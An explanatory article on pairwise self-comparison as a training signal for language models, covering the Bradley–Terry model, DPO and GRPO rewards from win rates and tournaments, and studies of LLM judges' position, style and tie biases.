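# Language models comparing their own outputs: pairwise self-comparison as a learning signal, and the reliability of LLM judges

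## What pairwise self-comparison is and why it is used

Pairwise self-comparison is a method for improving a language model on tasks that have no answer key, such as essays, advice and research reports. The model writes two or more outputs for the same task, a judge picks the better of two, and that decision is used to update the model or its instructions. The judge is usually also a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the outputs.

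*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to search the web, read pages and write long answers to open questions. The model writes eight reports for each question. In one version of the set-up, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads two reports at a time with a list of criteria for that question and picks one. It then compares the winners in the same way until one report remains. Reports that win more often get a larger reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the small model's weights to make text like the winners more probable and text like the losers less probable. Nobody supplies a correct report to copy or check against.

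In this loop, the model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. For a large language model (LLM), the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains. The model that compares the outputs is the *LLM judge*, and its list of criteria is a *rubric*. The result of one comparison is a *verdict*: first better, second better or, where the designers allow it, a tie.

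Training of this kind needs a *reward*, a number attached to an output that the algorithm is designed to increase on average, so somebody has to decide how to convert verdicts into numbers. Yang and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which rewards each output relative to the others sampled for the same prompt. The broader term *update signal* covers any information that determines how the system changes. It can be a reward, a pair of texts marked as preferred and rejected, which DPO (direct preference optimisation) takes as input, or a record of past verdicts that another model reads before it rewrites an agent's instructions.

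### Why an automatic check is not enough

Rewards are much easier to obtain when a task has a checkable answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a setup in which the policy answers a prompt and a deterministic function checks the answer, giving a positive reward if it is correct and zero if it is wrong. A few lines of code can compare a numerical result with the known result or run a program against its tests. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, gives mathematics and competition programming as typical verifiable tasks, and writing a research report as a task that people usually regard as non-verifiable.

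Two good reports on the same question can differ in structure, emphasis and sources, so a check that rewarded resemblance to a model answer would penalize good work. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) similarly says that there is no single gold-standard answer and that quality can be assessed from several valid perspectives. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) adds that people often leave partly unstated what a good long answer should contain, which makes a fixed list of criteria incomplete from the start, and that a judge may need recent material from outside its own knowledge to assess accuracy. It also notes that most openly available research agents were trained on short questions with checkable answers, and that this training does not extend to realistic long reports.

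A program can still check some features of a report. Yang and colleagues, for example, give a separate reward of 1 if the report follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. But a bad report can have the right format, the right length and plenty of citations.

Comparison may be useful even when a good check exists. Software tests divide attempts at a programming task into passes and failures, but they can't rank two attempts that both pass. If every attempt fails, all of them receive the same reward, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the policy compares its own attempts that had the same test outcome, and its preferences add a bounded reward to the one from the tests.

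### Why compare instead of scoring

An alternative to comparing pairs is pointwise scoring, where a judge gives each report its own mark, say out of ten. Yang and colleagues object that this forces the judge to reduce a long text and many criteria to one scale, and that the scale may drift, so that a 7 on one question need not mean the same quality as a 7 on another, or as a 7 later in training. The judge may also give eight reports on the same question nearly the same mark, which hardly helps GRPO tell them apart. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), where the policy proposes research ideas, argues more simply that no objective and universal criterion exists for scoring one idea alone, and that choosing between two is easier.

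Comparing every pair of outputs takes more judgments than scoring each output once. Eight outputs need eight scores but form 28 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of outputs. A verdict is also purely relative, so a poor report can win if the other is worse. For this reason, Yang and colleagues measure progress on a separate benchmark rather than by a rising tournament reward, since the opponents change as the policy changes.

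### Three arrangements

In the broad sense, self-comparison requires only that both outputs come from the same model, regardless of what judges them. In the strict sense, the model must also be the judge. Descriptions of these systems easily confuse the two senses.

*An outside judge compares two outputs of one policy.* This is self-comparison only in the broad sense. Yang and colleagues' research agent works this way, with a separate, larger model picking the winners. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, a policy called Scientific Thinker receives a seed paper and proposes a group of research ideas. Another model, Scientific Judge, compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it wins.

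In the strict sense, self-comparison means that a policy judges its own outputs by comparing them. Kimi K2 does this for tasks without a verifiable reward. According to aakashkumarnain's summary of *Kimi K2*, the developers first fine-tuned K2 on preference data so that it could act as a critic. K2 then writes responses as the actor and ranks them as the critic, using pairwise evaluations against several rubrics. The software-engineering policy in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* also qualifies, although when judging it sees a reference solution that it never sees while working on the task. This differs from the pure case that Pan and colleagues call self-reward, where a policy improves through its own feedback without additional rules or external models.

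A new version of a system can also be compared with its previous version. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the latest output with the one before, then revises the model's *harness* (the instructions, roles and workflow that make it work as an agent). The model's weights stay fixed. Both outputs come from the same underlying model, so the method fits the broad definition. It fits the strict definition only if that model also does the judging, and the evaluator can be a different model.

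A system can use pairwise comparison without comparing a model's own outputs with each other. At one stage of its development, *QUEST* (2026), another project on research agents, compared the policy's report with one from a separate teacher model. This judged the policy's work relative to the teacher's but did not directly rank the policy's own attempts.

What a policy can learn from a verdict depends partly on the judge. An outside judge may have information that the policy lacks. A policy that judges itself has no outside information unless its designers supply some, such as the reference solution. It can still learn if it recognises good reports more reliably than it produces them, and the strict form of self-comparison depends heavily on that difference.

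### The Bradley–Terry model

Verdicts are noisy. A judge that meets the same two reports twice may choose differently, and a small difference in quality should produce less consistent verdicts than a large one. The usual mathematical description of this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output *a* a latent quality *u*(*a*), a number that nobody observes directly, and relates the chance of winning to the difference between two such numbers:

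P(*a* beats *b*) = σ(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability and gives one half when the difference is zero.

Suppose report *a* has quality 1.2 and report *b* has quality 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the judge should prefer *a* in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. If report *c* has quality −0.8, *b* beats *c* with the same probability. The model also predicts how often *a* beats *c*, even if no judge has compared them. Their qualities differ by 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. In practice, we estimate the qualities from the wins. If *a* beats *b* in 80 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap between their qualities is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39.

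The probabilities depend only on the differences between qualities. Adding 10 to all three qualities leaves every probability unchanged, so a quality of 1.2 does not by itself show whether the report is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model, a model trained to predict such qualities from comparisons, as a proxy rather than an absolute measure. The formula is a tractable way to turn many choices into something an algorithm can optimise. Using it does not imply that human values really are single numbers or follow a logistic curve.

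Lee and colleagues, who apply the idea to versions of a harness, assume only that the curve is strictly increasing and equals one half at zero. This guarantees that whichever version wins more than half of the comparisons has the higher latent quality. The single scale is a stronger assumption, because it rules out a judge that usually prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*.

When Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted the basic formula to people's choices in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they had to account for ties and mistakes, which it leaves out. They recorded a tie as half a preference for each side. Bradley–Terry also implies that a large enough gap makes the verdict almost certain, but people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, the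 73% in the example falls to about 71%, and the probability cannot exceed 95% however large the gap.

Whoever does the judging, the calculated *u* measures quality as that judge sees it. If the judge prefers longer reports, length raises *u*, and nothing in the formula separates that increase from one due to merit.

### Where the method comes from

Learning from comparisons began with human judges. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks, such as scrambling an egg, where good behaviour is easy to recognise but a reward is hard to write down. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to assign rewards that predicted these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the agent trained on those rewards while more comparisons came in.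 They used comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than numerical scores. Both clips came from the agent being trained, so this was already self-comparison in the broad sense, with a person as the judge.

Later work applied the procedure to language models, and then models began to replace the human judges. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had an assistant write two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harmful answers. A separate feedback model, usually one that had only been pretrained on text, chose between them according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. These choices trained a preference model, which then supplied the reward. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, systematically studied language models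 as judges of open-ended chat answers. The judge chose the first answer, the second or a tie, and the study used these verdicts to evaluate finished chatbots rather than to train models. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single model to write and judge answers, but it scored them one at a time. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training with DPO.

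## How a judge model reaches a verdict on two answers

An LLM judge continues a prompt one token at a time, like any other language model, and a program then extracts a verdict from the continuation. The judge has no separate mechanism for comparing texts. The wording of the prompt and the method of extraction can both affect which answer wins.

### What the judge reads

The prompt usually contains the task, the two candidate answers under labels such as A and B, the criteria, and the required verdict format. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) includes a full example, adapted from Zheng and colleagues' prompt for MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and ethicality, and to disregard the order of the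 answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge writes a short comparison and ends with one of five symbols, ranging from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

Designers can drop the judge's explanation, give it fewer verdicts to choose from or narrow the criteria. For instance, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) asked judges only which of two answers better followed formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. Without a tie option, the judge has to name a winner even if the answers are equally good.

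### Reading the verdict

The simplest method is to let the judge write its verdict and have a program search the text for the agreed symbol. This works with any model but discards the probabilities behind the verdict. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that, where the verdict belongs, it assigns 0.45 to "A", 0.30 to "B" and 0.25 to other tokens. If the judge always writes the most likely token, the verdict is "A", just as it would be if "A" had a probability of 0.99.

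Reading the probabilities preserves that difference. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for judges that answer yes or no, and it carries over to a choice between two answers:

P(A) = *q*(A) / (*q*(A) + *q*(B))

Here *q*(A) is the combined probability of all tokens that express a verdict for A, and *q*(B) is the same for B. In the example, P(A) is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. P(A) may not match how often the judge is right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that asking the judge for the probability that A is better measured confidence more accurately than the token probabilities did, with an average calibration error of 0.12 compared with 0.27.

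The formula also assumes that the judge is about to give a verdict at the position the program reads. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, told five small judges to answer with exactly one character. On a benchmark of technical questions, three judges from the Qwen3 family began with an explanation anyway on 12% to 49% of pairs. A program that reads only the first token still finds some probability on each verdict symbol and reports a winner. On 924 pairs where the judge began with an explanation, the reported winner changed 89.7% of the time when the two answers swapped places, almost always because the program picked whichever answer came first. When the judge could finish writing, the winner changed 47.5% of the time.

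Overall accuracy hardly changed, because these judges were close to guessing on such pairs under either method. The shortcut therefore mainly harms measurements of a judge's consistency. The failure also depends on small details of the prompt. When the verdict labels were changed from X and Y to 1 and 2, the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B began with a verdict rose from 51% to 68%.

Many strong judge models give users only a written verdict, without token probabilities. *VERDI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models did not return these probabilities as of March 2026, and that OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was on.

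### What the full distribution adds

Wang and colleagues tested how much accuracy the written verdict loses by comparing the *mode*, the most probable judgment, with the *mean*, the average of all possible judgments weighted by their probabilities. Their judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test pairs came from MT-Bench and from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preferred answer.

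Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 9. It gives answer A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and it gives answer B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. Comparing the most likely scores gives a tie, because both are 7. Comparing the mean scores gives A the win, 7.4 to 6.2.

The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and test set. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time without writing an explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the gain came from pairs that were tied under the mode. For Llama, these made up 35% of pairs, and the mean reached 69% accuracy on them, with half credit for any remaining ties.

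A similar loss occurs when a judge reads each pair in both orders, the usual precaution against position bias. If the program takes a written verdict from each order and the two verdicts disagree, they cancel out. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict keeps the stronger preference. In one set-up with Llama, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

### Reasoning before the verdict

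When a judge model writes an explanation before its verdict, it predicts the verdict from text that includes the explanation. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that the written reasoning has already settled the decision by then, so the verdict token only copies it. The token's probability may be near 1 even if the judge could easily have written an argument for the other answer.

Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's individual scores on RewardBench averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When judges gave numerical scores and the program took their mean, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases.

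When choosing directly between two answers, the smaller judges relied heavily on explaining first. Without an explanation, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. GPT-4o did slightly better without one on RewardBench and slightly worse on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues recommend that large judges compare answers in pairs and small judges score them individually, in both cases without explaining first.

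The experiments tested only one explanation prompt per format, and the judges wrote brief explanations. The advice may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

### Scores, comparisons and a mixture of the two

*QUEST* tested both formats on research reports, and both failed. It began with pointwise scoring, in which the judge gave a report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion for failing, partly satisfying or fully satisfying it. The overall score was about 1 in roughly half of cases, which made good and poor reports hard to tell apart. *QUEST* suggests that this happened because a judge with nothing to compare against tends to be generous.

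The judge then compared the policy's report with one from a stronger teacher model, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Because the policy's early reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, the judge answered "lose" almost every time, and the scores fell towards zero. This failure came from the choice of opponent. Two reports from the same policy are much more evenly matched, so self-comparison should largely avoid the problem.

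The final design combines the formats. The judge reads the policy's report and a reference report together, but gives each its own score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The criteria fall under four headings (instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight) and vary with the task. A program combines the scores, using a weight for each criterion, into a total *J* between 0 and 1 for each report. It then calculates:

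score = *J*(candidate) / (*J*(candidate) + *J*(reference))

A comparison score above 0.5 means that the candidate beat the reference. Suppose the reference has a total of 0.70 and the policy's total rises from 0.55 to 0.60. A win/tie/lose verdict would be "lose" both times, but the comparison score rises from 0.44 to 0.46. *QUEST* sorts these scores into five reward levels, and this increase would double the reward from 0.25 to 0.5.

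These trials belong to the project's preliminary stage, but Landesberg found the same weakness in pointwise scores on a larger scale. GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, its separate scores tied 59.8% of the time. When it compared the same answers directly, it declared a tie only 3.9% of the time, so it could often tell apart answers that it had scored equally. Landesberg also measured *recovery*, which is 0% if the judge selects answers no better than chance and 100% if it always selects the best one. Comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

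Most of those pairs came from different models or from models given different instructions. A small pilot used four answers from a single model, which is closer to self-comparison, and suggests that pointwise scores do even worse in that setting. Over 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's scores tied on 69.4% of pairs and recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain.

Comparison lost its advantage when Landesberg asked judges to find the best of four answers by comparing every pair. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% this way, against 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% against 79.8%. The samples were small, at 100 and 40 prompts. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise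 one.

### When comparison favours the wrong answer

Comparing answers side by side can also draw a judge towards superficial differences. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction, while the other looks better but departs from it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each judge agreed with the human preference.

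| Judge | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

With all four judges, pairwise comparison did better than pointwise scoring on ordinary answers and worse on adversarial ones, although the adversarial gap was only two points with GPT-4o. The type of answer may not explain the whole reversal, because Jeong and colleagues also computed the pointwise scores differently. They averaged the scores over token probabilities on the adversarial set but used the written scores on the ordinary set, where ties would have been more common.

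When a judge model picks the worse answer, it has often noticed that answer's weaknesses. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer. Their method, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer in isolation and then use both analyses to choose between them. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%. Accuracy was only 68.7% when the judge saw both answers in the prompt that asked for the two analyses, so the benefit seems to come from analysing the answers separately. On ordinary answers, PREPAIR lowered the same judge's accuracy by about three points.

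Tripathi and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering tone without changing its facts, and then had the judge evaluate the answers again. Averaged over four Llama and Qwen judges, the preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers directly (pairwise) and 9% when it scored each separately (pointwise).

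They also made pairs in which one answer had a more appealing style but both followed every formatting instruction, as a program confirmed, so the correct verdict was a tie. When the judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, they chose a tie in just 2% to 7%, even though the prompt told them to assess only formatting. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between answers whose average scores did not differ significantly. Those choices often changed when the judge repeated the comparison.

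If a judge gives nearly every answer the same score, distracting features will rarely change its scores, so some of the robustness of pointwise scoring may just be insensitivity. Insensitivity can't explain all of it, because Tripathi and colleagues' judges did give lower scores to answers that broke the formatting instructions. The tendency to tie is a problem only when the answers differ in quality. Comparison is therefore most useful when the candidates differ in quality and neither has an appealing style that hides a fault. Separate scores are safer when many candidates are equivalent, or when a policy could have learned what the judge favors.

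On some tasks, neither scoring nor comparison is clearly better. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two overall. Many of its judges gave every reply the same score, but when the scores varied, scoring could work better than comparison.

### What a rubric changes

Without a rubric, the judge has to decide for itself what makes one answer better. A rubric replaces that general question with narrower ones and can supply facts for answering them. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) includes a pairwise prompt that uses a rubric. The judge receives the question, the rubric and two answers. It first discusses how well each answer meets the rubric and how the two compare, then scores each from 0 to 10, with equal scores counting as a tie.

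Each criterion in the rubric has a description, a weight and, where possible, a "gold" answer to check against. One example asks what President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines said about declaring a revolutionary government. The first criterion, with a weight of 4, is whether the answer states that he would not declare one. The second, with a weight of 6, is whether it gives his reason, that he would simply arrest people who posed a threat. With this rubric, a fluent answer with an invented reason should lose to a plain answer with the right one.

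The same model writes the questions, answers and rubrics and judges the answers, so this is self-comparison in the strict sense. Its one advantage as a judge is that it sees the source text, in this case a news article, when writing the rubric but not when answering. It is also instructed to write criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, because a criterion that every answer satisfies can't affect the result.

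A judge may not follow its rubric. In this pairwise prompt, the judge has to combine the criteria into an overall score itself, so a general impression may outweigh them. *QUEST* avoids part of this problem by collecting a score for each criterion and using a program to combine them.

Huang and colleagues used the pairwise prompt only as an alternative to their main method, which scores each answer separately against the rubric. They compared both methods with rankings from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. Pairwise comparison matched the full ranking better, with a rank correlation of 0.44, versus 0.34 for separate scoring. But their training uses only the answers that the judge ranks highest and lowest, and the two methods ordered those almost equally well. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the order in 84.4% of cases for pairwise comparison and 85.1% for separate scoring.

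## Turning verdicts into rewards

DPO can use a verdict directly, as a pair of one preferred and one rejected output. GRPO needs a number for every output in a group, so a program first has to combine the verdicts into rewards.

### Preferred and rejected pairs

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻ to the same prompt, training reduces this loss:

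loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(*y*⁺)/π_ref(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π_ref(*y*⁻)) ] )

π(*y*) is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer *y*, and π_ref(*y*) is the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in these probabilities. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) in place of the latent quality *u*(*y*). DPO therefore fits the policy's probabilities to the verdicts and needs no separate reward model.

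At the start, the policy is identical to the reference, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. The gradient from each pair is scaled by one minus the σ term, so it shrinks as the policy separates the two answers more clearly.

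The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, if the rejected answer's probability falls further. A narrow win also counts as much as an obvious one.

When a model writes more than two outputs, researchers must choose which pair to use. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), the policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, wrote 16 continuations of a passage, each 128 tokens long. An outside judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, compared all 120 pairs. The continuation with the highest win rate became the preferred answer, the one with the lowest became the rejected answer, and the other 14 were not used.

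After training, the policy's continuations beat the original model's 86.3% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B also judged these comparisons, using the same prompt as in training, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's particular preferences. But the average score on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning rose too, from 47.6 to 50.8.

In a related set of runs, aimed mainly at safety, the choice of pair strongly affected the results. A policy trained on single continuations of its own, with no judge, collapsed into meaningless text and won only 2.0% of comparisons with the original model. DPO raised the win rate to 60.0% when a judge chose between one continuation and a stronger model's rewrite of the source text, and to 73.6% when there were 16 continuations to choose from. Imitating the winner without using a rejected answer did not significantly improve quality.

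The runs with rewrites also show a practical advantage of DPO. As Tan and colleagues point out, DPO can learn from text the current policy did not generate, whereas GRPO can't. This helps most early in training, when the policy's outputs are all poor.

### Win rates within a group

For GRPO, the simplest reward is the win rate. If the policy writes *G* answers and the judge compares every pair, then

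*r*ᵢ = (wins of answer *i*) / (*G* − 1)

Voting theorists call this kind of count a Copeland score. GRPO converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how far the answer stands above or below its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Training then increases the following objective, averaged over the group:

min( ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·*A*ᵢ ) − β·KL(π, π_ref)

The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Many implementations calculate it token by token. Training pushes this ratio up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. Clipping limits the incentive to change it. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once an answer with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable. The KL term penalises the policy for drifting far from the reference model, measured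 by how much their probability distributions differ.

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A to D, and the judge compares all six pairs. A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Now suppose one verdict changes, so that D beats A.

| Answer | Win rate | Advantage | Win rate if D beats A | Advantage if D beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.34 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.45 | 2/3 | 1 |
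| C | 1/3 | −0.45 | 1/3 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 1/3 | −1 |

A and D move closer to the middle, as they should. But the advantages of B and C more than double in size, although no verdict about either has changed. The new verdict narrows the spread of the win rates, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences. The verdicts now also contain a cycle (A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A), yet the policy update has the same overall strength as before.

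### Full-sized updates from noisy verdicts

Whenever the rewards in a group differ at all, the squares of the advantages average exactly 1. The division removes any sign of how large or reliable the differences were.

If four answers are equally good and the judge picks each winner at random, the six verdicts can come out in 64 ways. In 24 of these, they form a consistent ranking, with win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and the same advantages as in the first half of the table. The answers can never all get the same win rate, because six wins cannot be divided evenly among four answers, and neither can 28 wins among eight. If the judge cannot declare a tie, then comparing every pair in a group of four or eight always produces a full-sized update, even when the answers are equally good.

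These random errors push training in different directions on different prompts, so they partly cancel over a long run and mostly make training slower and less stable. Consistent errors, such as a bias toward longer answers, accumulate.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for pointwise scores. As a policy improves, its outputs become more alike, and a judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge repeatedly scored the same outputs for one example query, its scores for a single output varied about as much as its scores for different outputs. GRPO enlarges these small differences even when they are noise. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same as scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

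Zhang and colleagues propose comparison as the remedy. GRPO normalises win rates the same way it normalises scores, so comparison can work only if the judge's verdicts on close pairs are more reliable than its scores. Some judges readily pick a winner between answers of equal quality, and for them comparison may replace one source of noise with another.

A more direct remedy is to skip the division, so that small differences stay small. The variant Dr. GRPO does this, and also changes how the length of an answer affects the update. When Yang and colleagues tried it with pointwise scores, it did worse than ordinary GRPO in three of four comparisons. They did not try it with win rates, where the case for it may be different.

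### Comparing every pair

The number of comparisons depends heavily on how the designers arrange them.

| Arrangement | Comparisons for *N* answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin (every pair) | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| One elimination bracket | *N* − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| One shared opponent from the group | *N* − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Separate pairs | *N*/2 | 4 | 8 |

Judging each pair in both orders, to counter position bias, doubles all of these figures.

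*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses the full round robin, with eight research ideas and 28 verdicts for each seed paper. The outside judge is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was first trained on 720,341 pairs of published papers to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. This training raised its accuracy on new pairs from 58.1% to 77.3%, where a prediction counted as correct only if it was right in both orders.

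A policy with 30 billion parameters, trained on this judge's verdicts, beat its original version in 81.5% of comparisons, and one with 4 billion parameters did so in 76.5%. The larger policy's win rate was 73.0% when it was trained with the same judge model before the judge's citation training. A better judge therefore helped, but a mediocre one was enough for most of the improvement. The judge was also much smaller than the larger policy.

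These win rates come from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on which idea would attract more citations, the same criterion the training judge used. The results therefore show that the policy learned to propose ideas that language models predict will be cited. Nobody carried out the ideas to test whether they were good.

### Tournaments

Yang and colleagues replace the round robin with elimination brackets. In a bracket of eight reports, each win earns a point, so the champion gets 3, the other finalist 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the other four 0. A bracket needs fewer comparisons than a round robin, but its scores depend on the draw. If the second-best report meets the best one in the first round, it scores 0, the same as the worst report. The method therefore runs several brackets, reshuffling the reports each time, and adds up the points. It rescales the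 totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0, adds the reward for correct format, and passes the sum to GRPO.

The table shows the results after one pass through the training data. The score comes from Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks. The untrained policy scored 32.13 on it.

| Source of the reward | Judge calls per question | Training time (hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
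| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 or more | 11.5 | 38.98 |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 |
| 1 bracket | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 |
| 2 brackets | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 |
| 3 brackets | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 |
| 4 brackets | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 |

The number of judge calls predicts training time poorly. A single bracket needs no more calls than separate scoring but took five times as long, presumably because each call contains two long reports and each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

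The scores don't rise steadily with the number of brackets, and each comes from a single training run. After a second pass through the data, the score for the model trained with three brackets fell to 47.81, while the score for the model trained with four rose to 55.04. Differences of several points may therefore be due to chance.

This affects the headline result, the tournament's lead of 4.52 points over the round robin after the second pass. That lead is the difference between the best of ten tournament settings (55.09) and a single round-robin run (50.57). The ten settings average 51.8, so a typical tournament leads by only about one point. The best method based on separate scores reached 50.71.

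The same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the training tournaments and produced these scores. When Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, evaluate the policies from the first pass, the four tournament policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the round robin. The advantage is therefore not just an effect of using one judge, although both judges belong to the Qwen family. On a benchmark of health questions, there was almost no gap, with tournaments scoring between 51.1 and 52.5 and the round robin scoring 51.7. Together, the runs are good evidence that tournaments can match a round robin with less compute, and weaker evidence that they train a better policy.

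Zhang and colleagues reduce the effect of chance in the draw by seeding the bracket. The policy first writes one output, the *anchor*, by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares every other output with the anchor, and the resulting order determines the draw, with the strongest output meeting the weakest. Eight outputs need seven comparisons for the seeding and seven for the bracket. The judge reads each pair in both orders, so the total is 28 calls, half as many as a round robin judged the same way.

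They report that the seeded bracket estimates advantages almost as accurately as the round robin, which they treat as the gold standard. This suggests that the bracket is a good substitute for a round robin with the same judge, but it doesn't show that the judge is right, because any consistent error by the judge would appear in both.

### One shared opponent

The seeding stage could also supply the reward by itself. Comparing every output with one shared opponent, or *pivot*, takes about as many comparisons as a single bracket and needs no successive rounds. But Zhang and colleagues note that while these comparisons show how far each output surpasses the pivot, they can miss subtle differences between the other outputs.

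Plain win-or-lose verdicts make the loss severe because they allow only two rewards. If B is the pivot in the four-answer example, A wins and both C and D lose, so the judge's preference for C over D disappears from the rewards. The choice of pivot also matters because an opponent that is far too strong beats every output, as in *QUEST*'s failed comparison with a teacher model.

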